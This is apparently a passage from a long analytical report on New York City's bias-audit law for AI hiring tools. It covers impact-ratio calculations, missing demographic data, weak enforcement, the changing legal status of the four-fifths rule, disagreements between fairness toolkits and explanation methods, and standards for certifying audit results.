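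Comparisons over time are just as difficult. Of 25 reports from 2023, only 13 had an identifiable successor in 2024, and some of the successors appear to use data from the same period. Some employers or auditors also erased the earlier report by posting the new one at the same web address. If a ratio rose from 0.78 to 0.85, a reader usually couldn't tell whether the vendor had changed the model, the auditor had changed the data, or different people had applied.

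### When applicants don't state their race

Auditors can calculate a group's rate only from people whose group they know. The law requires them to state how many people they left out for this reason, and in several audits this was far more than the number they included. Gerchick and colleagues used these numbers to work out how far each reported ratio could be from the truth. Let $a_{app}$ be the number of known applicants from group $a$, $a_{sel}$ the number of them whom the tool selected, and $x$ the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to group $a$, its selection rate $SR_a$ would lie between two limits:

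$$\frac{a_{sel}}{a_{app}+x}\le SR_a\le\frac{a_{sel}+x}{a_{app}+x}$$

The lower limit is the rate if the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper limit is the rate if it selected them all. Dividing each limit by the highest group's reported rate gives the limits for the impact ratio.

Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 White applicants and 90 of 200 Black applicants, and another 100 applicants don't state their race. The reported rates are 0.50 and 0.45, so the impact ratio is 0.90. If all 100 of those applicants are Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be as low as 90/300 = 0.30, if none of them were selected, or as high as 190/300 = 0.63, if all of them were. The impact ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27.

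It is unlikely that every unknown applicant belongs to one group, so Gerchick and colleagues also tried a milder assumption, in which the unknown applicants have the same racial mix as the known ones. In the example, about 17 of the 100 would then be Black, and the ratio would lie between 0.83 and 0.99. The choice of assumption matters a great deal across the real audits:

| Assumption about the unknown applicants | Ratios with a lower limit below 0.8 |
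|---|---|
| They all belong to the group in question | 70% |
| They have the same mix as the known applicants | 28% |

Both percentages show how often the published data can't rule out a breach of the four-fifths rule, not how many tools breach it. Gerchick and colleagues prefer the first assumption because it is the least restrictive, and they read research on how employers collect such data as suggesting that the second rarely holds. I think the 70% mostly measures how much data is missing, since with enough unknown applicants even a tool with no disparity would have a lower limit below 0.8.

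The range would narrow considerably if the audit also reported how many of the 100 applicants of unknown race the tool selected, which the employer knows. If the tool selected 50 of them, it rejected at most 50 Black applicants among them. The lower limit on the Black selection rate then rises to 90/250 = 0.36, and the lowest possible ratio rises from 0.60 to 0.72, if the White rate stays at 0.50. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing this number, but the law doesn't require auditors to do so.

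### What auditors said about the work

Auditors had doubts about the data. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. Most of the auditors liked the law's purpose but didn't think it worked well. Not everyone who had published an audit agreed to take part, so the interviews show what can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

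Getting data was one of the auditors' main difficulties. The employer hires the auditor, but the vendor may refuse to release the records, and confidentiality agreements between the two can block access. One auditor described taking an aggressive stance with vendors to get enough data. The rules also give almost no guidance on how to choose a sample. The same auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

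The city's rules forbid auditors from guessing applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said some still infer both from names. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women, because half the US population is. If an auditor assigns sex that way, without regard to the scores, men's and women's scores will look alike even if the tool favors one sex, just as they would if the scores were random.

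Groves and colleagues also found no agreement on who counts as an independent auditor. Some interviewees thought independence ruled out advising the client, while others sold advice alongside the audit. A few early audits came from another department of the employer. The law bars auditors with a financial stake in the employer or the tool but requires no licence or accreditation.

Some auditors did see benefits. One client ended up with a single document describing its AI system, and its staff began to feel entitled to an opinion on how the company used AI. Clients who learned of a disparity often first insisted that they had sent the wrong data, but at least some later accepted the result. These gains are modest, but an employer has to measure its selection rates before it can begin to correct them.

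### The employers who published nothing

The 116 audits are also a biased sample. In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report. The employers were mainly those that hire Cornell University students, so the study covers few low-wage jobs, and it took place only months after enforcement began.

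We can't conclude that the other 253 employers broke the law. Some may not use these tools, and others may have decided their tools fall outside the definition. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one. They wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

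An employer with a bad result also has a good reason not to publish it. Fines for one continuing violation come to at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. Auditors told the researchers that some clients had paid to audit a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the results. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York. The published ratios are therefore probably better than those of hiring tools in general.

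### How the city enforced the law

The city mostly waited for complaints, although enforcement could have made silence riskier. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

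The department had reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential issues in the same material. These concern the audit and disclosure rules, not whether a tool discriminated, and several could involve the same company. But even if half of them were harmless, the department would have missed most of the problems. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so its reviewers may not have known what to look for.

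The department accepted most of the recommendations and promised to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, also expect stricter enforcement. They wrote for the blog of DCI, which sells these audits. DCI would gain from stricter enforcement, as would a law firm like DLA Piper.

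The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department also has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In October 2026, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The commissioner also has subpoena power. If the department can use that power under Local Law 144, it could demand internal records showing how much weight an employer gives to a score, which would do much to solve the problem of null compliance.

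### A useful record or false comfort?

In the law's favor, it produced measurements that hardly any employer would otherwise have published. Researchers can now compare auditors' methods, and doing so revealed the random scores and the impossible ratios. Wright and colleagues think the law's main benefit is to make employers consider what their tools do. One employer told them it no longer uses such tools for jobs in New York.

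The argument against compulsory audits is that people read them as proof of fairness. Early news coverage described the law as making companies prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist". One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of bias, although the public version doesn't appear to give the number of applicants in each group. Another published a dashboard that showed every result in green, based entirely on test data. BABL AI, the firm of Lam and colleagues, stated that a tool had "passed" various standards in audits that lacked race or sex data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm with a "failed" result. This doesn't prove that the firm is lenient, because clients could decline to publish bad results.

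On balance, the audits' bad results are more useful than the good ones. A ratio of 0.6 based on hundreds of people in each group gives a regulator or lawyer a reason to investigate, and the employer had no incentive to make the result look worse than it was. A ratio of 0.95 could come from a fair tool, but it could also come from pooled jobs, missing data, a lenient cut-off or a selective sample.

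The city could make good results more informative without changing the calculations. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive, machine-readable files, version numbers for tools, and a clear account of where the data came from. The City of New York's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2025) notes that the city has no standard auditing process or central place for agencies to publish their reports.

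Even then, the audits would help regulators and researchers more than applicants. Someone who learns that a tool has an impact ratio of 0.85 for people like them might prefer a human recruiter, but employers must offer one only if another law requires it, such as to accommodate a disability. The audit law also doesn't require anyone to measure human recruiters' impact ratio, which could be worse.

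## How far can the numbers be trusted?

An audit can mislead even when it has plenty of applicants, separate results for each job and no missing group data. The ratio may not have the legal meaning its name suggests, and another library might have produced a different ratio. The outcomes in the data may be wrong or missing. If the auditor also explains individual predictions, those explanations can change with the software's settings. Auditors have remedies for all of these problems, but each remedy has limits.

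### "Disparate impact" in law and in software

Under US law, a hiring practice has an unlawful disparate impact if it disproportionately harms a protected group and the employer can't justify it. In many toolkits, "disparate impact" is just one group's selection rate divided by another's. Watkins and Chen, who first made their case in a 2022 technical report with Michael McKenna, argue that computer scientists mistook one guideline, written for federal investigators, for the whole legal concept.

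A plaintiff first has to show a disparity and its cause, which involves choices that no library automates. For example, a plaintiff who claims that the hiring of Brooklyn firefighters has a disparate impact on women must decide whether to compare the firefighters with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Some plaintiffs have lost because they chose too broad a population. Courts also give more weight to significance tests than to the four-fifths rule. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary, and the plaintiff can respond with an alternative that would do less harm.

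Watkins and Chen trace the software version to a 2015 computer science paper by Michael Feldman and colleagues, which changed the guideline in four ways:

| Federal guideline | 2015 definition | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact | A ratio of 0.8 or less is disparate impact | A tool that recommends 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women passes the first and fails the second |
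| Covers employment decisions | Covers any favourable outcome | People apply an employment rule to loans or bail |
| Compares every racial, ethnic or sex group | Compares two groups | A combined minority group hides a low rate for one part of it |
| Divides by the highest group's rate | Divides by the majority group's rate | Gaps look smaller if a minority group does best |

Watkins and Chen are right about all four, but they go too far in calling the metric irrelevant to a legal finding. In a large sample, the disparity behind a ratio of 0.33 will also be statistically significant on any sensible test, and a crude warning that everyone understands has some value. The harm comes from treating a passing ratio as proof of compliance. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in a law review, likewise criticise developers who use the rule to measure whether a tool complies with discrimination law.

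### What toolkit documentation promises

Watkins and Chen looked at seven toolkits in February 2022 and found that six suggested an 80% threshold. Aequitas applied it to other measures too, such as false positive rates, and its sample report stated that if the ratios were in range, "this audit will pass". The documentation of pymetrics' audit-AI described a ratio above 0.80 as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", although the threshold is a guideline, not a legal requirement.

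They were alarmed that people had downloaded these toolkits at least 600,000 times. But 58% of those downloads were of Fairlearn, the one toolkit that didn't suggest a threshold or use the legal term. Leaving out the threshold doesn't always help, though. They found a data scientist who looked for one in Fairlearn, didn't see any, and used the four-fifths rule from AI Fairness 360 instead.

The documentation has improved unevenly since then. Fairlearn's documentation now has a section on the rule, which it introduces as "one very common misuse". *Group Fairness Metrics*, a course text that uses Fairlearn, warns that satisfying such a metric doesn't imply legal compliance. By contrast, undated documentation from the monitoring company Fiddler wrongly calls disparate impact "the only legal metric available" and states that the ratio has to be above 80%. Fiddler does divide the lower rate by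 the higher one, which is closer to the guideline than the 2015 definition was.

### The rule's standing in 2026

Toolkits still use the four-fifths threshold, but the federal government is abandoning the policy behind it. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of 9 June, concludes that the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, are unconstitutional. Its main objection is that the Guidelines make employers liable for unequal outcomes regardless of likely intent, which pushes them to hire by race.

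The opinion also interprets Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, much more narrowly than the guidelines do. It presumes that aptitude tests and other selection procedures are job-related. An employer need only show that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose, while a plaintiff must prove that the particular practice caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative would have caused a smaller one. The opinion still allows statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination, and it doesn't address age discrimination.

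Other agencies have moved in the same direction:

- **Federal hiring:** the Office of Personnel Management removed references to the guidelines from its rules on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026).
- **Credit:** since 21 July, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rules have stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability, as Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) explains. Lenders can still be liable under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026).
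- **Consumer protection:** the Federal Trade Commission has stopped bringing disparate-impact cases, as reported in Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

The EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, but it doesn't appear to have published the final rule by early December. The law firm Ogletree (2026) stresses that Title VII itself is unchanged, so applicants and state agencies can still bring claims. Employers may even lose an accepted method for proving that a test is job-related, which the guidelines gave them. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) argues for using the statute against AI hiring tools. Burrows thinks the central issue is whether a tool measures what the job requires, which can't be determined from selection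 rates.

The opinion could also create a new risk for vendors, because it treats even race-neutral changes as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that reasoning, a vendor that keeps searching for another model until the ratio exceeds 0.8, as pymetrics did, might face a claim. The opinion doesn't bind courts, and they may well reject this view.

The safest remedy is for the auditor to report the rates, counts and intervals, name the law that applies, and leave the legal conclusion to a lawyer. This doesn't remove the uncertainty, and an employer with jobs in several states may need several legal conclusions from the same table.

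### One set of predictions, several ratios

Because Fairlearn, AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas compare different groups, they gave different ratios for the earlier résumé tool. They can even disagree about which group stands out, as Fairlearn's 18 invented records show. The model selects 3 of 4 people in group a, 3 of 6 in group b and 4 of 8 in group c. To set chance aside, imagine a hundred times as many people with the same rates:

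| Comparison | Result | Between 0.8 and 1.25? |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest rate with the highest (Fairlearn) | 0.50 / 0.75 = 0.67 | No |
| Everyone else with the largest group, c (AI Fairness 360, if the auditor names c as privileged) | 0.60 / 0.50 = 1.20 | Yes |
| Each group with the largest group, c (Aequitas, if the auditor names c as the reference) | a: 1.50; b: 1.00 | a: no; b: yes |

All three calculations are correct, but only Fairlearn's doesn't depend on which group the auditor names. A careless reader of Aequitas's result might think the model had harmed group a, which does best.

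The acceptable range also varies, even within one toolkit. According to *Fair Enough* (2021), AI Fairness 360 treats ratios from 0.8 to 1.2 as fair. But Watkins and Chen quote one of the toolkit's tutorials, whose formula gives a range of 0.8 to 1.25. If a tool selects 50% of the privileged group and 61% of the other, the ratio is 1.22, which is outside the first range but inside the second. Swapping the two rates gives 0.82, which is inside both.

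Ratios are also unreliable when a favourable outcome is rare. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reports fairness statistics for a model on employment data from a US census survey. The impact ratio by race was 0.0000, the worst possible, although selection rates differed by at most 0.13 percentage points. At least one group therefore had no positive predictions, and the highest group's rate was only 0.13%. A significance test found no clear difference (p = 0.27). An automatic check would have reported an extreme disparity if it used the ratio, but almost none if it used the difference.

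A group's rate can also be undefined. If no one in a small group is qualified, its true positive rate is zero divided by zero. A library that records this as 0 will report a large gap, while one that skips the group may report no gap. An auditor should therefore check the counts before trusting either figure.

Some tools return more than two classes, but many measures accept only two. Grazioso et al. (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, built a library, FairMetrics, that measures how much the results change when someone merges the classes. Suppose a hiring tool sorts 100 men and 100 women as follows:

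| | Not recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Women | 40 | 50 | 10 |

The impact ratio is 1.00 if the auditor merges the two favourable classes, but 0.25 if the auditor counts only "highly recommended". Reporting every class separately avoids this problem, but it requires more comparisons and so raises the chance of a false alarm.

### The same model on different hardware

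The same code and data can give different ratios on different machines. Computers round numbers, and graphics processors can add them in different orders, so a person whose score is very close to the cut-off can end up on either side of it.

*Same Model, Different People* measured how much the impact ratio by race varied between runs on census data about income. The ratio was 0.3201 with high-precision arithmetic, but it ranged from 0.3021 to 0.3204 in runs on NVIDIA processors. One set of restrictions on how the processors did the calculation narrowed the range across all the machines to between 0.3199 and 0.3204.

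All of these values are far below 0.8, so none would change the verdict. But a shift of 0.018, the width of the wider range, could turn a ratio of 0.81 into a failure. An auditor can record the hardware and numerical precision and repeat any close result on a second machine. If the vendor runs the model on a remote server, the auditor may not know which hardware produced the predictions.

### Catching mistakes in the code

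Outright mistakes are harder to spot than differences in definition because nobody documents them. Watkins and Chen's 2022 report contains two. One gives the upper limit of the symmetric rule as $1/(1-\tau)$ instead of $1/\tau$. For a threshold $\tau$ of 0.8, this makes the limit 5 instead of 1.25, so a programmer who copied the formula would pass a model that selected one group four times as often as another.

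They also state that counting the unfavourable outcome instead of the favourable one turns the ratio into its reciprocal. The German Credit data is a counterexample. With the usual faulty sex labels, the proportion of women who are good risks, divided by the same proportion for men, is 0.897, and its reciprocal is 1.12. The ratio for bad risks is 1.27. Neither mistake affects their legal argument, but either would matter in a software library.

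An auditor can catch many such errors by running the code on a small table with answers worked out by hand. The table should include at least:

- three groups of different sizes, where the largest group doesn't have the highest rate;
- a group with no qualified people and another with nobody selected;
- outcomes coded as 1 and 2 as well as 0 and 1;
- a ratio of exactly 0.80.

These tests cover only the mistakes that someone has thought of. Running a second library can reveal others if both libraries define the metric the same way. In 2021, *Fair Enough* found that AI Fairness 360 included only seven of Fairlearn's 16 metrics. Agreement between two libraries is weak evidence that a result is correct if they share code, as Interpret and Skater do, or if the auditor passes the same wrong column to both.

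### Outcomes that nobody observed

Suppose the code is correct and the auditor wants to compare true positive rates, the share of qualified people in each group whom the tool recommends. A company knows how well its employees perform, but not how the applicants it rejected would have performed. In this invented example, an auditor tests a new tool on past applicants:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
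| Applied | 100 | 100 |
| Hired | 20 | 40 |
| Hired and performed well | 18 | 30 |
| Of these, recommended by the new tool | 15 (83%) | 24 (80%) |
| Rejected, but recommended by the new tool | 12 of 80 | 24 of 60 |

The rates of 83% and 80% suggest that the tool treats women slightly better. But they leave out 80 women and 60 men, some of whom would have done the job well. The auditor can calculate how much this matters. Let $g$ be the number of good employees in a group, $k$ the number of them whom the tool recommends, and $r$ and $s$ the numbers of rejected applicants whom it does and doesn't recommend. The true positive rate then lies between two limits:

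$$\frac{k}{g+s}\le \mathrm{TPR}\le\frac{k+r}{g+r}$$

The limits are 15/86 = 0.17 and 27/30 = 0.90 for women, and 24/66 = 0.36 and 48/54 = 0.89 for men. The data is therefore compatible with a large gap in either direction. Suppose half the rejected applicants in each group, 40 women and 30 men, would have done well. If the tool recommends 8 of those women and 15 of those men, the true rates are 0.40 for women and 0.65 for men.

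Such wide limits are discouraging, but they show uncertainty that a comparison of 83% with 80% leaves out. To narrow them, a company could hire a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally reject, and a bank could approve a few randomly chosen loans it would normally refuse. This costs money, and small experiments provide little information. If 5 of 10 employees hired this way performed well, the 95% interval for the share who perform well would still run from about 19% to 81%.

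Outcomes that the company did record can be wrong too. Suppose 50 women do a job well but their managers give only 35 of them a good rating. A tool that recommends exactly those 35 has a measured true positive rate of 100%, but its actual rate is 70%. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. The auditor needs a second measure, such as sales figures, and has to consider whether that is biased as well, for instance because managers give men the best customers.

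### When the test sample differs from the applicants

Selection rates can be calculated without outcome data, but they depend on who is in the sample. The people in pymetrics' bias group had not applied for the jobs in question, which may explain why models that passed when tested on that group did badly for some real applicants.

A model can produce this result without using race. For example, a model might recommend 60% of people with relevant experience and 30% of those without, whatever their race. If half the people in each racial group of the test sample have experience, the model recommends 45% of each group and the impact ratio is 1.00. If 80% of the real White applicants but only 30% of the real Black applicants have experience, it recommends 54% of the White applicants and 39% of the Black applicants, and the ratio is 0.72.

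An auditor who knows the applicants' experience can reweight the test sample to match theirs. In this example, that gives exactly the right answer. In practice, the applicants may also differ in ways that nobody recorded, and reweighting can't correct for those. Testing the model again on real applicants is better, but auditors can do that only after the model has affected some of them.

### Group labels that software guessed

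Some auditors fill in missing labels with software that guesses sex or race, usually from names. Random errors in these guesses make a gap look smaller. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 350 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.70. The software mislabels 20% of each group at random. It then labels 800 women and 200 men as women, and the tool selected 280 + 100 = 380 of them. It labels the other 1,000 people as men, and the tool selected 400 + 70 = 470 of them. The measured ratio is 0.38/0.47 = 0.81, so a tool that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass.

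If the two groups are the same size and have the same known error rate $e$, the measured gap is $(1-2e)$ times the true gap, so the auditor can correct it by dividing by $(1-2e)$. Here $e$ is 0.2 and the measured gap is 9 percentage points, so the true gap is 9/0.6 = 15 percentage points.

The correction fails if the errors in guessing sex are related to whom the tool selects. If the tool had rejected all 200 mislabelled men, the measured rates would be 0.28 for "women" and 0.57 for "men", a ratio of 0.49, and the gap would look much larger than it is. An auditor can check the guesses against a sample of people who stated their sex or race, but those who didn't may have less typical names and so be mislabelled more often.

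### Explanations that change with the settings

A surrogate explanation depends on which imaginary cases the software generates. For example, a tool might score applicants by years of experience $x$, using the formula $100-5|x-10|$. The score rises by 5 points a year up to 10 years and then falls, perhaps because the employer considers very experienced people overqualified. An applicant with 8 years of experience wants to know whether more would help.

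The software generates imaginary applicants, spreads them evenly over some range, and fits the best straight line to their scores. The slope of that line is the explanation:

| Range of experience | Points per extra year | Variation in scores that the line explains |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 10 years | +5.0 | 100% |
| 4 to 12 years | +3.4 | 82% |
| 0 to 16 years | +1.8 | 40% |
| 0 to 30 years | −2.4 | 57% |

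The last line correctly describes the average trend across all the applicants, but advice based on it would be wrong for this person. It also fits its sample better than the line for 0 to 16 years, which at least has the right sign. A good fit therefore doesn't guarantee that the explanation suits the person who asked for it.

A narrow range has a drawback too, because it makes the estimated slope less precise. Real tools use many features, and the ones that the surrogate leaves out add noise. Suppose they shift the imaginary applicants' scores with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 100 imaginary applicants between 6 and 10 years, the 95% margin of error on the slope is about ±3.4, so the slope might be 2 points per year with one random seed and 8 with another. Halving the range doubles the margin to ±6.8, and then even the sign is uncertain. With 10,000 imaginary applicants, the margin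 for the original range falls to ±0.34.

The auditor should therefore repeat the explanation with several seeds and ranges and report how much it changes. Adding more imaginary applicants will reduce the variation caused by the seed, but not the variation caused by the range. With a million of them spread from 0 to 30 years, for example, the software would return −2.4 with almost any seed, but a different range could still give a different number.

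### When explanation methods disagree

Different methods can also disagree about a model that anyone can read. Take a tool that recommends applicants who have either five years' experience or a referral from an employee, and an applicant who has both. Three common approaches give different accounts of the referral:

| Method | Result for the referral |
|---|---|
| Remove one feature at a time | Contribution of 0, because experience alone is enough |
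| Shapley values, on which SHAP is based | Contribution of 0.5, with the other 0.5 for experience |
| Counterfactual search | The applicant must lose both to be rejected |

Shapley values are calculated by switching a comparison applicant's features to the real applicant's one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in the prediction from each feature. Here the comparison applicant has neither feature, so whichever is switched first changes the prediction, and each gets half the credit. If the comparison applicant already had a referral, both contributions would be zero.

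An auditor who worries that referrals favour the friends of a mostly White workforce could miss the problem by removing one feature at a time, even though none of these methods gave a wrong result. For a fairness audit, I would trust the counterfactual result most, because anyone with access to the tool can check it by changing the inputs. But it describes only one applicant, and a search that changes only one feature would find nothing.

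Simple models like this are useful for testing explanation software because the right answer is known. An auditor can run each method on a few of them, with and without overlapping features, before using it on a vendor's model. The auditor can rule out a method that fails, but one that passes may still fail on a model with 64 features that interact. Companies can also deliberately make explanations and audit samples misleading, so the auditor shouldn't leave the settings or the choice of cases to the company under audit.

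## What would make a toolkit's output strong enough to certify on?

Accountants, testing laboratories and aircraft makers already have rules for when one party may rely on another's measurement. Most of these rules apply to fairness measurements with little change.

### How much evidence is enough?

When accountants check something other than past financial accounts, they can follow the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), which requires evidence that is sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. Pymetrics tested its models on 10,000 past players, which was a sufficient number, but those players hadn't applied for the jobs. Data from a few hundred real applicants would have been more appropriate evidence of how the models treat applicants.

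The standard has two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states the conclusion positively, for example that a vendor's selection rates follow the stated criteria in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only whether anything suggested that the rates were wrong. The report must also warn readers that limited assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

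For limited assurance on a résumé tool, an auditor might recalculate the ratios and ask the vendor's staff how they drew the sample. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also have to verify that the vendor's controls over the data exist, perhaps by tracing some applicants back to the employer's records. At either level, the audit file must let an experienced auditor with no connection to the engagement understand the work, the results and the main judgements.

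The criteria have to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A pooled impact ratio of at least 0.8 is easy to understand but hardly complete for a vendor with a separate model for each job. If the vendor asks to switch from separate to pooled results after seeing bad results in a draft, the auditor needs a reasonable justification for agreeing and can't disregard the evidence already collected.

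The auditor must also turn down the work if the client's limits on its scope would leave no basis for a conclusion. The Northeastern team had a basis for its conclusion about pymetrics' code, but not for one about real applicants.

New York's bias audits, which have no pass mark, resemble what accountants call "agreed-upon procedures", where the accountant carries out specified checks and reports the results without giving an opinion. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) doesn't count this as assurance, so a vendor who presents such a report as assurance of fairness claims more than the work supports.

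### Competent testers and independent certifiers

Laboratories that test products can seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, which covers their competence, impartiality and consistent operation. UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, says in *Preparing for ISO 17025 assessment* that impartial experts assess whether a laboratory can produce valid and reliable results. A certified management system isn't enough, because there are also technical requirements, which Intertek Inform, a seller of standards, lists as including competent staff, validated methods, calibrated equipment and evaluation of measurement uncertainty.

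A fairness tester would have to report more uncertainty than a library's confidence interval covers. The tool discussed earlier had an impact ratio of 0.90, but 100 applicants didn't state their race. The 95% confidence interval, which accounts only for chance, runs from 0.76 to 1.06, while the missing answers alone could put the ratio anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27.

Calibration has a rough equivalent too: the hand-worked test table does for a library what a known weight does for a laboratory's scales.

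ISO/IEC 17065 sets requirements for organisations that certify products. The certifier can't have designed the product or advised the client on it, and the people who decide on the certificate can't have evaluated the product. A one-person firm therefore couldn't certify products, though it could still test them.

### When does the measuring software need its own test?

Aircraft makers use software tools to check flight software, and a faulty tool could miss a dangerous error. The aviation standard DO-330 describes how to "qualify" a tool, or show that it is fit for a particular use. FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the US aviation regulator, accepts DO-330 as one method of qualifying a tool.

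Many tools don't need qualification. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a group of the standard's users, explains in *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) that a tool needs qualification only if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody independently verifies its output. A compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, usually doesn't need it because engineers test the resulting program.

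How strict the process is depends on what the tool could do wrong and how critical the flight software is. A tool that could insert an error into the most critical software has to meet 76 objectives. One that could only fail to detect an error has to meet 14, and its user doesn't need records of how the developers built it. The requirements can fall between these two if engineers rely on a checking tool to justify skipping some other check, according to the *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* from LDRA, which sells such tools.

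By analogy, most functions in a fairness library would fall into the easiest group. A function that calculates an impact ratio can miss a problem, but it can't change the model. Fairlearn's methods for altering a model could introduce errors, so they would need much stricter treatment. The impact ratio function would move into the intermediate group if a vendor stopped having people review rejected applicants because the ratio looked good.

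Qualification applies to a tool in a specific setting. If the tool or its environment changes, the FAA expects an analysis of the change, and tools used for checking may need to be verified again. An auditor who called Fairlearn "qualified" would therefore have to name the version, the packages installed with it, and a specific use, such as comparing selection rates for a system with two outcomes.

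Carmakers assess their tools under ISO 26262. As Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* describes, engineers first assess whether a malfunction in a tool could matter, and then how confident they are that someone would prevent or detect it. If they are highly confident, the tool needs no qualification.

By this test, the simplest fairness functions need almost no qualification, because anyone with the group counts can recalculate an impact ratio in a minute. Nobody can check surrogate explanations or counterfactual searches by hand on a model with 64 features, so most of the effort of qualifying a fairness toolkit should go into its explanation functions.

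Engineers sometimes use two tools instead of qualifying one. In *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019), the developers trained models with both PyTorch and TensorFlow, two machine-learning frameworks. They concluded that neither framework needed qualification, because the two have different internal designs and the team tests the final models extensively. The testing is the better reason, because both frameworks often rely on the same NVIDIA code for graphics-processor calculations, and an error there could affect both.

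### What toolkits supply and what is missing

Together, these rules suggest eight things that a certifier would need before relying on a toolkit's output:

| Requirement | What a current toolkit supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Validated tool | Public code, usually with automatic tests | Tests for the auditor's particular use, with known answers |
| Fixed version | A version number | A saved copy of the library and every package it uses, and a note of the hardware |
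| Proof that the tested model is the deployed one | At best, a hash of the trained model | Evidence of what runs in production, including the cut-off and any overrides |
| Representative data | Group sizes and missing values | How someone drew the sample, and how it compares with real applicants |
| Justified criteria | A menu of measures, sometimes a default threshold | Reasons for the groups, the measure and the limit, recorded before the test |
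| Independence | Code that an outsider can run | An outsider with access to the data and no stake in the result |
| Repeatability | A script | The same model and data, and an agreed tolerance for small differences |
| Validity over time | Functions that can run again | An expiry date, and a list of changes that would invalidate the result sooner |

Programmers could soon fill most of the gaps in validation, versioning and repeatability. But the worst failures at pymetrics and in the German Credit demonstration came from the choice of people and groups, which a flawless library wouldn't have corrected.

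Strength on one requirement doesn't make up for weakness on another. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* builds this into its ratings, which run from 1 to 4. A system's overall rating is the lowest one given to any stage of its development or use. A rating of 1 means the auditor didn't get enough access to judge, so a company can't improve its rating by withholding unfavorable records.

Audits of machine-learning systems need a different approach to validity over time from the one accountants use. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor has no duty to do further work after the date of the report, but a vendor may retrain its model the following week. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that findings state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when these no longer hold. The proposal is meant for developers of the most capable general-purpose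 AI, but it suits a résumé tool just as well, whose audit could lapse when the vendor retrains the model or an employer changes the cut-off.

### Hashes, signed logs and a second run

Hashing is the easiest technical remedy. Before a test, the company and the auditor hash the model, data, script and list of criteria. They sign the hashes and enter them, with the date, in a log that accepts additions but no changes. After each run they add the result. If the company later edits the limit or swaps the data, the hashes no longer match. The log also gives the auditor the uneditable record of runs that the German Credit demonstration lacked, though it can't show attempts the company made privately beforehand.

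Saparning would apply this to the whole audit file. Software would hash and date every document, and would not score a system until all required documents were present. The certificate would expire, and the certifier could revoke it after a serious incident. Saparning expects the check to prevent "paper compliance", which is too optimistic, because a valid hash doesn't show that a document's statements are true.

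A second party can also repeat the test. This catches invented figures, missing steps and results that depend on one person's computer, and it requires no new technology. It can help show whether the tested model is the one in use. The auditor draws past applications at random from the employer's records, scores them again with the audited model, and compares the recommendations with those the employer received.

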